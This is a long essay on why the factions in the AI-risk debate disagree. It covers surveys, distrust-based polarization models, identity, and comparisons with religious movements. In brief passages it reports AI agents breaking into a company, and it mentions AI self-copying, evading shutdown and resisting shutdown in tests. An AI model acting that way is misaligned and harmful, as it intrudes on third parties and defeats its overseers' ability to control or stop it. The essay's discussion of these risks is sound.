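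The mean rose much less than the median, from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could move only in large jumps. Most people (61%) didn't change their answer. Of those who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% became more worried and none became less worried. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried.

The speaker co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted a week. Some people may also have felt pressure to give the answer that seemed expected. The difference between newcomers and experts is still plausible. It might mean that experts are unwilling to change their minds, but it would also appear if everyone were reasonable, since experts had presumably already heard Soares's arguments and taken them into account.

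### Where the arguments part

None of this shows whether people disagree about what will happen or about how much it matters. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (*Why They Disagree*, 2025) looked for an answer in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which AI researchers and executives have argued at length. They used a group of language models to break each guest's reasoning into claims, including some left unstated. The models then compared optimists with pessimists to look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if each pair settled everything else.

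The models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk and classified 82% as reaching conclusions that one person couldn't consistently hold. The table gives the root disagreements on this and two other subjects, as reported in the paper's September 2026 revision. Disagreements over definitions make up the small remainder.

| What the two sides disagreed about | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companions |
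|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both think extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually, whether people could recover from a serious failure, and whether the long history of defences catching up with new threats applies to AI. LeCun told Fridman that AI will improve gradually and that defences will keep up, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and said that humanity would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

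These are factual questions that evidence could in principle answer, but some of the evidence would come too late. If Yampolskiy is right that there is no second chance, nobody can test his claim by waiting for the first catastrophe.

The method has limits. Guests may not give their real reasons on a podcast, and this one favours technical discussion. Most of the paired guests never spoke to each other, so the models had to guess where they disagreed, and a short conversation might have cleared up some of those disagreements. Two human reviewers found no problems with 196 of 200 arguments the models had extracted, but this checked only the extraction, not the comparison. Values may also be easy to miss, since by the models' count guests left 42.5% of their value claims unstated.

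FRI's sceptics support the finding anyway. One of them called a 1% risk of catastrophe "a high risk". Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. Sceptics like these want much the same thing as the concerned. Even Yudkowsky and the accelerationists share some hopes. Yudkowsky opposes building superintelligence now, but he told the worldview essay's author that it is humanity's only real chance of eventually settling other galaxies.

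Values probably matter more in the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics, which Koçak and colleagues didn't study. They compared optimists with pessimists, and an ethicist worried about biased hiring software and a safety researcher worried about extinction are both pessimists. Values seemed to play a larger role in the arguments they studied about AI companions, though with only 65 arguments the difference was not statistically significant. For example, Andrew Huberman, a podcast guest who dislikes AI companions, didn't deny that they could make people less lonely, but he doubted that comfort from a machine should count as the same good. Ethicists and safety researchers could likewise agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether a small chance of extinction should come before certain harm to people now.

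### An agreement between opponents

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* had become the standard representatives of the two sides by November 2025, when writers from both published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with a long list of shared beliefs. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that alignment was unsolved and that nobody should yet put AI in charge of critical systems. They also wanted companies to be more open and governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

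The two sides' most important agreement was that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and when it will arrive, which is closer to an ordinary disagreement over evidence than anything FRI found. Arvind Narayanan's worry about fully closed-loop self-improvement fits this shared view well.

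The agreement has limits, because the two sides can still argue about whether a particular system counts as strong AGI. The two groups of writers who signed it were also unusually patient, and neither included anyone from MIRI or e/acc.

### What changed in 2026

The events of 2026 are a rough test of whether people change their minds in response to new evidence. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. This was much closer to the evidence the sceptics had asked for in 2023 than another high test score would have been, because it happened in the real world and hurt someone.

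The break-in didn't by itself settle the best crux identified by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), because breaking into a company doesn't show that an AI can copy itself or avoid being shut down. The question can't be answered "no" before 2030, when most of FRI's other questions also come due. Even then, the two sides may dispute the result because of the question's wording. A reader commenting on FRI's LessWrong post complained that one of the study's criteria was far harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers. If an AI met the easier criteria but failed that one, both sides could claim to have been right.

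Some powerful people changed position. Altman favoured regulating powerful models in 2023, but by mid-2025 he was describing progress as gradual and manageable. After the break-in, according to The New York Times, he said it might be time to slow down. This shift was in line with the evidence from his own company's systems, but he was also facing a Senate inquiry into the attack, which gave him another reason to sound cautious.

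Musk's case is less clear. He wrote that "Dario is right" about slowing down, but his stated belief about the danger had hardly changed. He had warned about it for years while spending heavily on his own AI company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei's plan, though he wanted the details worked out, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed "deliberate pacing". Neither Hassabis nor Nadella had ever dismissed the risks.

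People at the other end mostly kept their positions. Sacks criticised Amodei's proposal, and Huang kept arguing that companies shouldn't ask for more regulation. President Trump rejected the executives' calls for limits, which made agreeing with them politically awkward. The New York Times made its map within about a week of Amodei's essay, so it may have missed people who took longer to think. The map also recorded what people wanted governments and companies to do, and a person can come to favour a slower pace without changing their p(doom).

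The concerned also changed their views, but further in the direction they already leaned, with many becoming more frightened after METR's November report. They may have been right to, but people who accept alarming news about AI should also be ready to accept reassuring news. The three FRI participants who became less worried in 2023 show that some of them can.

Ethicists' views have been tested less, because no one has pressed them as a group to name their cruxes. The closest thing to a test is Hoes and Gilardi's work, which should have made them less sure that doomsday headlines distract the public, but no less sure that the headlines distract ministers and funders.

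Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, reacted to the events of 2026 much as FRI's sceptics might have. He acknowledged that the risks of AI were rising but dismissed the fear that it would wipe out humanity.

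## Can reasonable people still split into factions?

Much of the argument over AI risk is about facts. Sharing evidence usually brings people who disagree about facts closer together, but not always, even when they want the same thing and read the same studies. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) gives the example of Lyme disease, an infection that ticks spread. Some doctors think the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics, so they prescribe long ones for patients with lingering symptoms. Most doctors blame those symptoms on earlier damage or other illnesses. Nearly everyone wants the patients to get better, but the majority regard the minority as quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry. By the 1990s, patients were sending death threats to Allen Steere, who first identified the disease, because he had warned that doctors were diagnosing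 it too often.

### How distrust makes camps

O'Connor and Weatherall built a computer model to test whether distrust alone could cause such a split. Its simulated scientists, or agents, choose between two treatments. They all know that the old one works half the time, but not that the new one is better. Each agent has a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely she thinks it is that the new treatment is better. Agents above 0.5 try the new treatment, while the rest use the old one and learn nothing from it. Everyone sees everyone else's results.

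If agents take all results at face value, they always end up agreeing, usually on the truth. O'Connor and Weatherall changed the model only by having each agent trust a result less if the person reporting it has a very different credence from her own. This is sensible, because a colleague who believes many things you consider false may well be bad at judging evidence.

The agents update with a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that might not be real. H is the claim and E is the reported result:

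P_new(H) = P(H if E) × P_new(E) + P(H if not E) × P_new(not E)

How far the agent believes the report depends on the distance d between the two credences and on m, which sets how quickly distrust grows with distance:

P_new(E) = 1 − d × m × (1 − P(E))

Under the combined formulas, the agent moves only a fraction 1 − d × m of the way towards the credence that full trust would have given her.

Suppose an agent gives a claim about AI a credence of 0.20. Someone whose credence is 0.90 reports a test result that has a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. Before the report, the agent gave such a result a probability of 0.48 (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4). If she fully trusts the report, her credence rises to 0.33 (0.16 ÷ 0.48). If she knew the result had not occurred, it would fall to 0.08. The distance between their credences is 0.7, so her new credence depends on m as follows.

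| Attitude to the source | m | Belief that the result is real | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Partial distrust | 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Complete distrust | 2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Suspicion of being misled | 2 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

An agent with complete distrust ignores the report. O'Connor and Weatherall tried both this version and one in which a suspicious agent moves away from the reported conclusion, as in the last row. Five independent results of this strength would take a fully trusting agent from 0.20 to 0.89, but an agent with complete distrust would still be at 0.20 after five hundred.

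Agents who start fairly close together can also move further apart. In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, two agents have credences of 0.6 and 0.3. The more hopeful one tries the new treatment, gets a good result and rises to 0.88. The other discounts this result and rises only to 0.45. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the doubter will trust the next result even less. If she had fully trusted the first result, she would have reached 0.68 and the gap would have shrunk to 0.20.

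Across all the settings in which doubters simply ignore colleagues whose beliefs are far from their own, half of the simulations ended in permanent camps, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong answer. These percentages depend on which settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried. When distrust was too mild for anyone to ignore anyone else completely, the agents always agreed eventually, but took two or three times as long. The camps last because the doubters have stopped testing the new treatment and no longer listen to the people who test it. No agent is lazy or dishonest, and each follows a defensible rule, but the group ends up with more false beliefs than if everyone had trusted each other.

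The AI debate has a similar division of labour. A sceptic who thinks AI takeover is a fantasy has little reason to spend years testing for it, so most of the evidence about it comes from people she disagrees with. Likewise, much of the evidence of bias in AI systems comes from ethicists, and Roytburg and Miller found that safety researchers seldom write papers with them. But this is only an analogy, since the comparison doesn't measure how much anyone discounts a result because of who reported it.

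### When distrust is sensible

The model makes distrust look worse than it often is, because all its agents share honest data. O'Connor and Weatherall point out that in 1954 the heads of the big tobacco firms set up a research committee that selectively published misleading results. A doctor who ignored the committee was better off than one who trusted it. AI companies likewise have a financial interest in much of what they publish about their own products, so an ethicist who discounts it may be protecting herself from marketing.

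O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results keep differing from most other people's, rather than sources whose opinions differ from your own. They also suggest asking neutral researchers to review the evidence, but such researchers are hard to find in AI. METR is independent of the AI companies, but its staff are friends with company employees, which gives a suspicious reader a reason to discount its findings.

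Outsiders can also mistake distrust for bias. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence on whether it deters crime, and both sides became more convinced of their views. People often cite this as proof of confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that fits what you already believe. But *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which something that looks like confirmation bias appears even though an agent's trust doesn't depend on what she already believes. So if a sceptic and a safety researcher read the same report on an AI system and both become more certain, this doesn't prove that either is biased.

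### Favouring a group that means nothing

O'Connor and Weatherall's agents have no loyalty to anyone. Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested how little it takes to create group loyalty. He and his colleagues showed schoolboys in Bristol paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, then assigned each boy to a group at random but told him the groups were based on which painter the boys preferred. Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could give none to himself.

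Most of the boys favoured their own group, and many accepted less money for it to get further ahead of the other. On one scale, for example, a boy could choose anything from 19 points for his own group and 25 for the other down to 7 for his own and 1 for the other. Options near the low end made sense only if he cared more about beating the other group than about how many points his own group got.

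Tajfel and John Turner later developed social identity theory, which holds that people get part of their self-respect from their groups and so want those groups to compare well with others. The theory predicts that an AI camp would sometimes reject a law that helped both it and its rivals if the rivals would get the credit. The insults the camps trade fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because the camps also disagree about things that matter. The coalition that signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* is a counterexample, since its members worked with people they had been insulting for years.

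Tajfel's experiments also have limits. The boys may have given more money to their own group because they expected its members to do the same for them, and they were dividing money rather than weighing evidence.

A more direct test is under way. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* registers an experiment, scheduled for August to November 2026, in which some participants will reflect on their economic identity before dividing $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. If this reflection changes how they divide the money, identity affects what people want done about AI. The experiment doesn't test identification with the camps in the AI risk debate, though, so it won't show how much loyalty putting "e/acc" in a profile creates.

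### Protecting the group's beliefs

Identity can affect beliefs as well as money. The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people resist facts that would put them at odds with their group, a tendency he calls identity-protective cognition. This can be quite reasonable for an individual, whose opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but who can lose friends if their group disagrees with it.

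Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this idea against a simpler one, that people fight over science because they understand it badly. They showed some Americans invented results from a skin cream trial. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, compared with 107 and 21 among those who didn't. More people recovered with the cream, but the recovery rate was lower (75% against 84%), so the cream seemed to do harm. Other participants saw similar results on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers usually interpreted the skin cream results correctly, whatever their politics. On guns they did much better when the correct answer suited their side, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives were the furthest apart.

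If that is right, clever people are especially good at defending what their group believes, which would be a problem in a debate that involves so many mathematicians. But the result has replicated poorly. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists five studies that didn't find it, including *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which the researchers committed to a plan in advance. Kahan and Peters replied in 2017 to early reports of failed replications, and the question remains open.

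Even the original result has an explanation that doesn't involve identity. Someone who has read many studies of gun control has good reason to check a table that contradicts them carefully, and someone who is good with numbers is more likely to find a fault in it.

Identity-protective cognition also requires people to know what their group believes. For years, it was unclear what the American political parties believed about AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators, studied debates in three states, and found broad support for AI policy in both parties. They attribute this partly to the lack of settled coalitions and party cues.

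The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a poll of voters in which 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. Party had no significant effect on support for strict regulation once the pollsters accounted for age, income, ideology and other factors.

The parties differ more on trust. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center (2025). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the parties viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024, but that Republicans viewed them much more favourably two years later. This would fit the idea that people use party to decide whom to believe before they use it to decide how dangerous AI is. But Republicans may just trust a Republican government. The polls are also about voters, so they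 offer little evidence on whether identity affects how researchers read a safety report.

### When the moderates leave

A group can become more extreme without anyone in it changing their mind. In his early essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky compares this to a way of cooling a cloud of trapped atoms. The fastest atoms escape and take more than their share of the energy, so the rest are colder on average. He argues that when a group suffers a scandal or a failed prediction, the doubters leave first, and the fanatics lose the people who had been restraining them.

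For example, five members of a group might have p(doom)s of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with an average of 50%. If the person at 10% gets fed up and leaves, the average rises to 60%. The person at 30% is now the odd one out, and if she leaves too, the average rises to 70%. The remaining members then hear fewer objections, so they may change their minds as well.

Yudkowsky's examples include Ayn Rand's followers, many of whom left after learning of her affair with her deputy, and a mailing list on which a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left or stopped posting. He also uses *When Prophecy Fails*, the classic book on a flying-saucer cult, but a recent reassessment disputes the book's account, so it is a weak example. He concludes that groups should tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified. He thinks even an articulate troll can be useful, because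 the troll makes milder critics look reasonable. But he also thinks that to get any work done, technical forums have to exclude people who don't know the subject, and LessWrong screens newcomers for the same reason.

The AI debate has plenty of departures that fit this pattern. When Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 because they thought it careless, OpenAI presumably became less cautious on average, even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind. On the other side, a post on the EA Forum in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed, argued that effective altruism was probably undergoing evaporative cooling. But people who left over a fraud weren't necessarily moderates about AI. To show that cooling happened, someone would have to compare what the leavers believed before they left with what the others believed. AI safety has also been growing fast, and new doubters can join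 as quickly as others leave.

### Hiring and training

People also choose which group to join based on what they already believe. Suppose a hundred students read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and ten find it convincing. Eight of those ten become AI safety researchers, and so do two of the other ninety. A survey of the new researchers would find that 80% accept the book's argument, although only 10% of the students who read it did. The survey result would mostly reflect who took the job, rather than the strength of the argument. The same thing happens at an AI company that attracts people who think AI is worth building, and at an ethics conference that attracts people who think technology firms have too much power.

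The AI debate provides direct evidence of selection. Before Soares spoke at Harvard, 93% of the people in Kestin and Soares's sample already agreed that reducing AI existential risk should be a global priority. Fellowships and reading groups then add to this effect by teaching newcomers which arguments matter, and managers tend to hire people who already know those arguments.

Agreement within a field is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the people who would have disagreed never joined. The field may still be right, since the ten students may have understood the book better than the other ninety.

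### Why opinions come in bundles

If someone thinks AI might kill everyone, you can often guess their views on several other questions. Some of these guesses are easy to justify. A person who expects superhuman AI within ten years has reason to worry about extinction, favour limits on AI chips and expect mass unemployment. One premise supports all three opinions, so holding them together need not be a sign of factional loyalty. The same may be true of Field's two clusters, AI as a tool and AI as an agent, since anyone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own should also think that people can switch it off.

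Other combinations of opinions are harder to explain. How much water data centres use has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would obey its makers. If people's opinions on the two were correlated, something other than logic would have to be the cause.

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, show that distrust can be enough to split reasonable people into factions. They gave the agents in their earlier model two unrelated questions and had them trust each other according to how far apart their credences were on both combined. Suppose two people are 0.3 apart on data centres and 0.6 apart on extinction, and m, which sets how quickly trust falls with distance, is 2. If the listener considered only data centres, she would move 40% of the way towards the credence that full trust would give her. Counting both questions, the distance is 0.67 (the square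 root of 0.3² + 0.6²), so she ignores the other person's evidence about data centres because they disagree about extinction. Over time, agents come to listen to the same people on both subjects and to share their opinions on both.

In another version, Weatherall and O'Connor started with a population already split in half on one question. When a new question came up, opinions on it tended to divide along the same line. Which half took which side varied from run to run, because nothing connected the two questions. They note that the old split could just as well be a social identity such as party or race. An identity can therefore come with opinions that have nothing to do with it, even if nobody is trying to protect the group.

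They present this as a possible explanation and accept that many real bundles of beliefs have a common cause. The result also depends on how agents decide whom to trust. If agents judged each other by the question on which they agreed most, discussing more questions would bring them together. That is roughly what happened in November 2026, when people who disagreed about nearly everything else agreed about Anthropic.

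One way to test whether a shared premise explains why certain views go together is to compare people who agree on the premise. If views on extinction risk still predict views on AI's water use among people who all expect superhuman AI in the 2030s, then that expectation doesn't explain the link.

*The Politics of AI* similarly examines party and the use of AI. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they used AI frequently. The gap became statistically insignificant when the researchers accounted for education, and it reversed when they added occupation and industry. Democrats were more likely to have jobs in which people use AI. The exception was the party gap in fear of losing a job to AI, which these differences didn't explain.

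### Telling the causes apart

Distrust, identity and honest differences in starting point can all cause two camps to disagree about the same evidence. If something about the evidence changes, how the camps react should depend on which of these causes divides them.

| Change | Distrust of opponents | Group identity | Different starting points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source that both sides trust confirms the result | Gap shrinks | Gap mostly remains | No special effect |
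| People check the data themselves | Gap shrinks | Gap mostly remains | No special effect |
| People get paid for accurate answers | No special effect | Gap shrinks | No special effect |
| Opponents produce much more evidence | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap closes |

Two people who trust the evidence equally but start at 20% and 1% should both double their odds after the test result in the worked case. The first goes to 33% and the second to 2%, so the gap grows from 19 points to 31, and the second person looks stubborn. After ten such results, they would be at 99.6% and 91%. A small movement, or even a growing gap, therefore does not prove distrust or tribalism. A gap that persisted after a lot of evidence would be a stronger sign of either.

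Distrust and identity are harder to separate, because people often distrust someone for belonging to the wrong group. People in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected to learn a lot from their peers' changes of mind, which fits both explanations.

An experiment could show whether readers judge a source by its opinions or by its group. Readers would all see the same test result, but some would hear that it came from an accelerationist with a p(doom) of 30%, and others that it came from a safety researcher with a p(doom) of 1%. If their trust depends on the p(doom), they are judging the source by its opinions, as O'Connor and Weatherall's agents do. If it depends on the label, identity is affecting whom they trust.

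Such an experiment would also have to measure what each reader thinks the result means. A sceptic may think an AI is equally likely to resist shutdown in a laboratory test whether or not AI is dangerous. She could then trust the researchers completely, have no loyalty to any camp and still not change her mind, however many times they repeated the test. The simplest precaution is to ask both sides beforehand how likely they think the result is if AI is dangerous, and how likely if it isn't.

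## In what ways do these communities resemble religious movements?

Many people in the AI debate think their opponents share a religion. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* quotes Marc Andreessen describing people worried about AI risk as an "apocalypse cult". In Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organise the 2023 pause letter, accuses some AI companies of a "pseudoreligious pursuit" of an alternative God. Émile Torres thinks that both sides belong to the same faith and disagree about how the world ends.

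### What counts as a religion

Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, described religion in 1912 as a unified system of beliefs and practices about sacred things that joins its followers in a single moral community. He deliberately left out gods because some forms of Buddhism don't have them. In 1966 the anthropologist Melford Spiro included superhuman beings in his definition, describing religion as an institution through which people deal with such beings in ways their culture has taught them, such as prayer or sacrifice. Devoted football fans come close to meeting Durkheim's definition, but they clearly don't meet Spiro's because their rituals don't involve superhuman beings.

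Definitions of millenarian movements vary just as much. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, uses a broad one from the historian Frederic Baumgartner, which requires only a belief that a coming fundamental transformation of society will change everything. Thelot adds that some scholars reserve the word "millenarian" for people who expect a violent upheaval first. Norman Cohn, a historian of medieval sects, set five conditions. His millenarians expect a salvation that the faithful will share, on earth and soon. They also expect it to make life perfect rather than just better, and supernatural powers to help bring it about.

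Anyone who expects superintelligence to remake the world within ten years meets Baumgartner's definition, as most communists did, but Cohn's definition is much stricter.

### Heaven in a computer

The best-known comparison is in the religion scholar Robert Geraci's 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, which compares ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The ancient writers felt out of place in a wicked world and expected God to replace it with a new one and give them purified bodies to live there. Moravec and Kurzweil were unhappy with bodies that wear out and brains that think slowly. They expected machines to create a far better world, which people could enter by moving their minds into computers. In Geraci's reading, the steady progress of technology has the role that God had in the ancient texts.

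Geraci was writing about enthusiasts, which suits the original meaning of "apocalypse". The word comes from the Greek for "revelation", and ancient apocalypses encouraged people in hard times by promising that things would come right. Kurzweil therefore resembles their authors more than Yudkowsky does. When the Associated Press asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes.

In the same article, Geraci says that this way of talking has hardly changed since he began studying it, but that what used to be very weird is now "kind of everywhere". He gives two reasons. One is that Sam Altman now has a financial incentive to say that AGI is near. The other is that human beings are "inherently religious", so people in Silicon Valley who have given up ordinary religion look for transcendence in their machines. The second reason is harder to check, because if both churchgoing and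 atheists' excitement about computers show that people are religious, it is hard to see who could count as evidence against the claim.

The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork online and in person among transhumanists and groups interested in the singularity, and found both hope and despair about the same expected future. In a 2020 article she looked at posts by people who felt "blessed by the algorithm", often because a platform had shown their work to a large audience. Her examples are a reason to be careful about treating religious language as evidence that a community resembles a religious movement. People who have never heard of e/acc or MIRI talk about software this way, often as a joke, because it makes decisions about them that they can't see or influence.

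### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and Timnit Gebru make a more ambitious claim, about history as well as resemblance. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians think the singularity would be good and want to help it happen, and modern cosmists hope to merge with technology and spread through space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym began as a convenience. Whenever the two mentioned Nick Bostrom in a draft, they had to list the same movements he had belonged to or influenced.

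Gebru and Torres published their paper in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. According to the abstract, engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI for safety. Gebru and Torres therefore ask why so many people treat building AGI as an obvious goal, and they answer that the values behind the goal come from Anglo-American eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by selective breeding. Some later imagined leaving humanity behind, and Julian Huxley, a eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Torres traces a line from there through the Extropians to today's AI companies.

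In Torres's account, accelerationists and people worried about AI risk want the same future of digital minds, immortality and space colonies. They disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that future arrives. Torres groups e/acc with the TESCREAL movements, although it emerged too late to be included in the acronym.

Most of the religious comparison comes from Torres, who points out that the movement promises immortality, a paradise without suffering, and resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen. Torres grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost that faith, and has said that transhumanism then filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate" from TESCREAL. Having belonged to both may help Torres notice similarities that others miss, or may lead them to see similarities too readily.

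Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects that the bundle hides the most important disagreement. Brennan reads Andreessen as expecting AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone, or make everyone immortal and take apart the asteroid belt to collect the sun's energy. Brennan also rejects Torres's claim that people like Yudkowsky favour extinction, saying Yudkowsky hates death more than almost anyone Brennan has met. This dispute is partly philosophical. If a computer ran a copy of your memories and personality, Brennan might say you had survived, while Torres would say a machine had replaced you.

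The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL thesis is "highly polemical" and leaves out much of the history of AI. One example is the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. Its organisers hoped to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence, more than thirty years before the Extropians. Gebru might reply that she sees eugenic undertones in those years too, but then TESCREAL would be less necessary as an explanation. In a 2023 essay, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes complained that the thesis resembles a conspiracy theory and overlooks left-wing futurists. Torres answers that the concept is new and increasingly used, and that people are right to be upset about a powerful movement they consider dangerous and often racist.

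The personal links are real, but they don't show that everyone in the bundle wants the same thing. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI, and money from effective altruists helped start Anthropic. But Gebru herself said at the Truthdig event that rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism need not involve transhumanism. A person who gives a tenth of their salary to malaria charities can be an effective altruist without having any opinion about uploading minds. Brennan accepts that the camps have a lot in common, and says that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran".

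### Transformation, salvation and damnation

Thelot divides millenarian stories into six stages: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity might not survive, a rescue from above, and utopia. In the AI version, people have frail bodies and limited minds, and technologists foretell something better. Then people lose their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence threatens to kill everyone, a researcher solves alignment just in time, and humanity lives happily in a digital world.

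The match is weaker than it looks, because Thelot assembled the story from several people, taking the paradise from Kurzweil and the danger from Yudkowsky. The stages are also very loose. One of Thelot's examples of a rescue is scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, yet an asteroid-monitoring programme is not a millenarian movement.

The concerned expect a total transformation, and many expect it soon. But Thelot describes catastrophe as a necessary step towards paradise, while Yudkowsky doesn't see extinction as a step towards anything. The Last Judgement also separates the faithful from the wicked, whereas the rogue superintelligence he fears would kill everyone, including the staff of MIRI.

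The closest parallel to hell in these communities is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong. It proposes that a future superintelligence that wanted to exist as early as possible might punish everyone who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and banned the subject, saying that it had badly upset some readers. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein treats believers in the Basilisk as a larger and more influential community than an actual AI church. He doesn't say how many believers there are, and the ban suggests that Yudkowsky saw the idea as a hazard rather than a doctrine.

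Accelerationists' beliefs are closer to traditional, hopeful visions of apocalypse. An early e/acc website said its authors had "no affinity for biological humans" and wanted to preserve "the light of technocapital". Guillaume Verdon's movement also has its own version of damnation, because he considers a failure to accelerate the real existential threat.

Company leaders give the most detailed descriptions of a future that resembles heaven. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which takes its title from a poem, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could defeat most diseases, lift billions out of poverty and revive liberal democracy. Altman has called his company's technology "magic intelligence in the sky". Amodei's promises mostly resemble public health goals on a much larger scale, and he made them on the condition that everything goes right.

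### Texts and moral demands

Every camp has texts that newcomers are supposed to read. For people worried about AI risk, these include Yudkowsky's early essays, known as the Sequences, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But economics has founding texts too, such as Adam Smith's, and a founding text becomes scripture only when people are no longer allowed to disagree with it. Plenty of AI safety researchers think Bostrom's book has aged badly, and they don't lose their jobs over it.

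Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" looks much more like a creed. Many of its sentences begin with "We believe", and it ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Kurzweil and Beff Jezos. Andreessen presumably meant the religious language to provoke. He also writes that techno-optimists are not utopians and accept that human nature has limits, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

Both sides make heavy moral demands. Effective altruists often pledge 10% of their income, which many people have compared to a tithe, and choose careers by how much good they expect to do. Andreessen's manifesto asks for less sacrifice, but it calls deaths that a delayed AI would have prevented "a form of murder", so each side can accuse the other of mass killing. Company leaders demand less, mostly asking people to be patient and subscribe to their products.

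### Community life and doubters

By Durkheim's standard, the rationalists come closest to being a religion. They live together, marry each other and share a moral purpose. Since 2011 many have also met each December for a "Secular Solstice", an evening of songs and speeches about the universe, human progress and the danger of losing it all. The organisers deliberately borrowed some of this from religious services because they thought atheists were missing something. Accelerationists have memes, parties and a shared enemy, but less of a common life, and the customers of an AI company don't form a community.

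Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the camps to sects and says that "they really want to convert us all". The camps differ in how they treat doubters. Strict sects usually shun heretics, but the rationalists still invite them to parties. Brennan described regularly going to parties where half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct". Among accelerationists, "decel" (short for decelerationist) is the usual insult for anyone who wants to slow down. Leaving either camp is easy, although someone whose housemates, employer and spouse all belong to it has more to lose.

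### Worship and the supernatural

Almost nobody in this debate worships anything. The clearest exception is Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer who worked on self-driving cars. He registered a church called Way of the Future with the American tax authorities and told them it would promote the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In 2017 he told *Wired* that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human would in effect be a god. He closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining money, a little over $172,000, to a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 he announced that he was bringing it back and that a "couple thousand people" were joining. The church passes Spiro's test if its members actually address the machine in some way, but it has had no visible influence on any faction.

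Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, who thinks the Christian resurrection of the dead and the singularity are the same event. Cannon said the difference between him and Kurzweil is that Kurzweil would say God doesn't exist yet.

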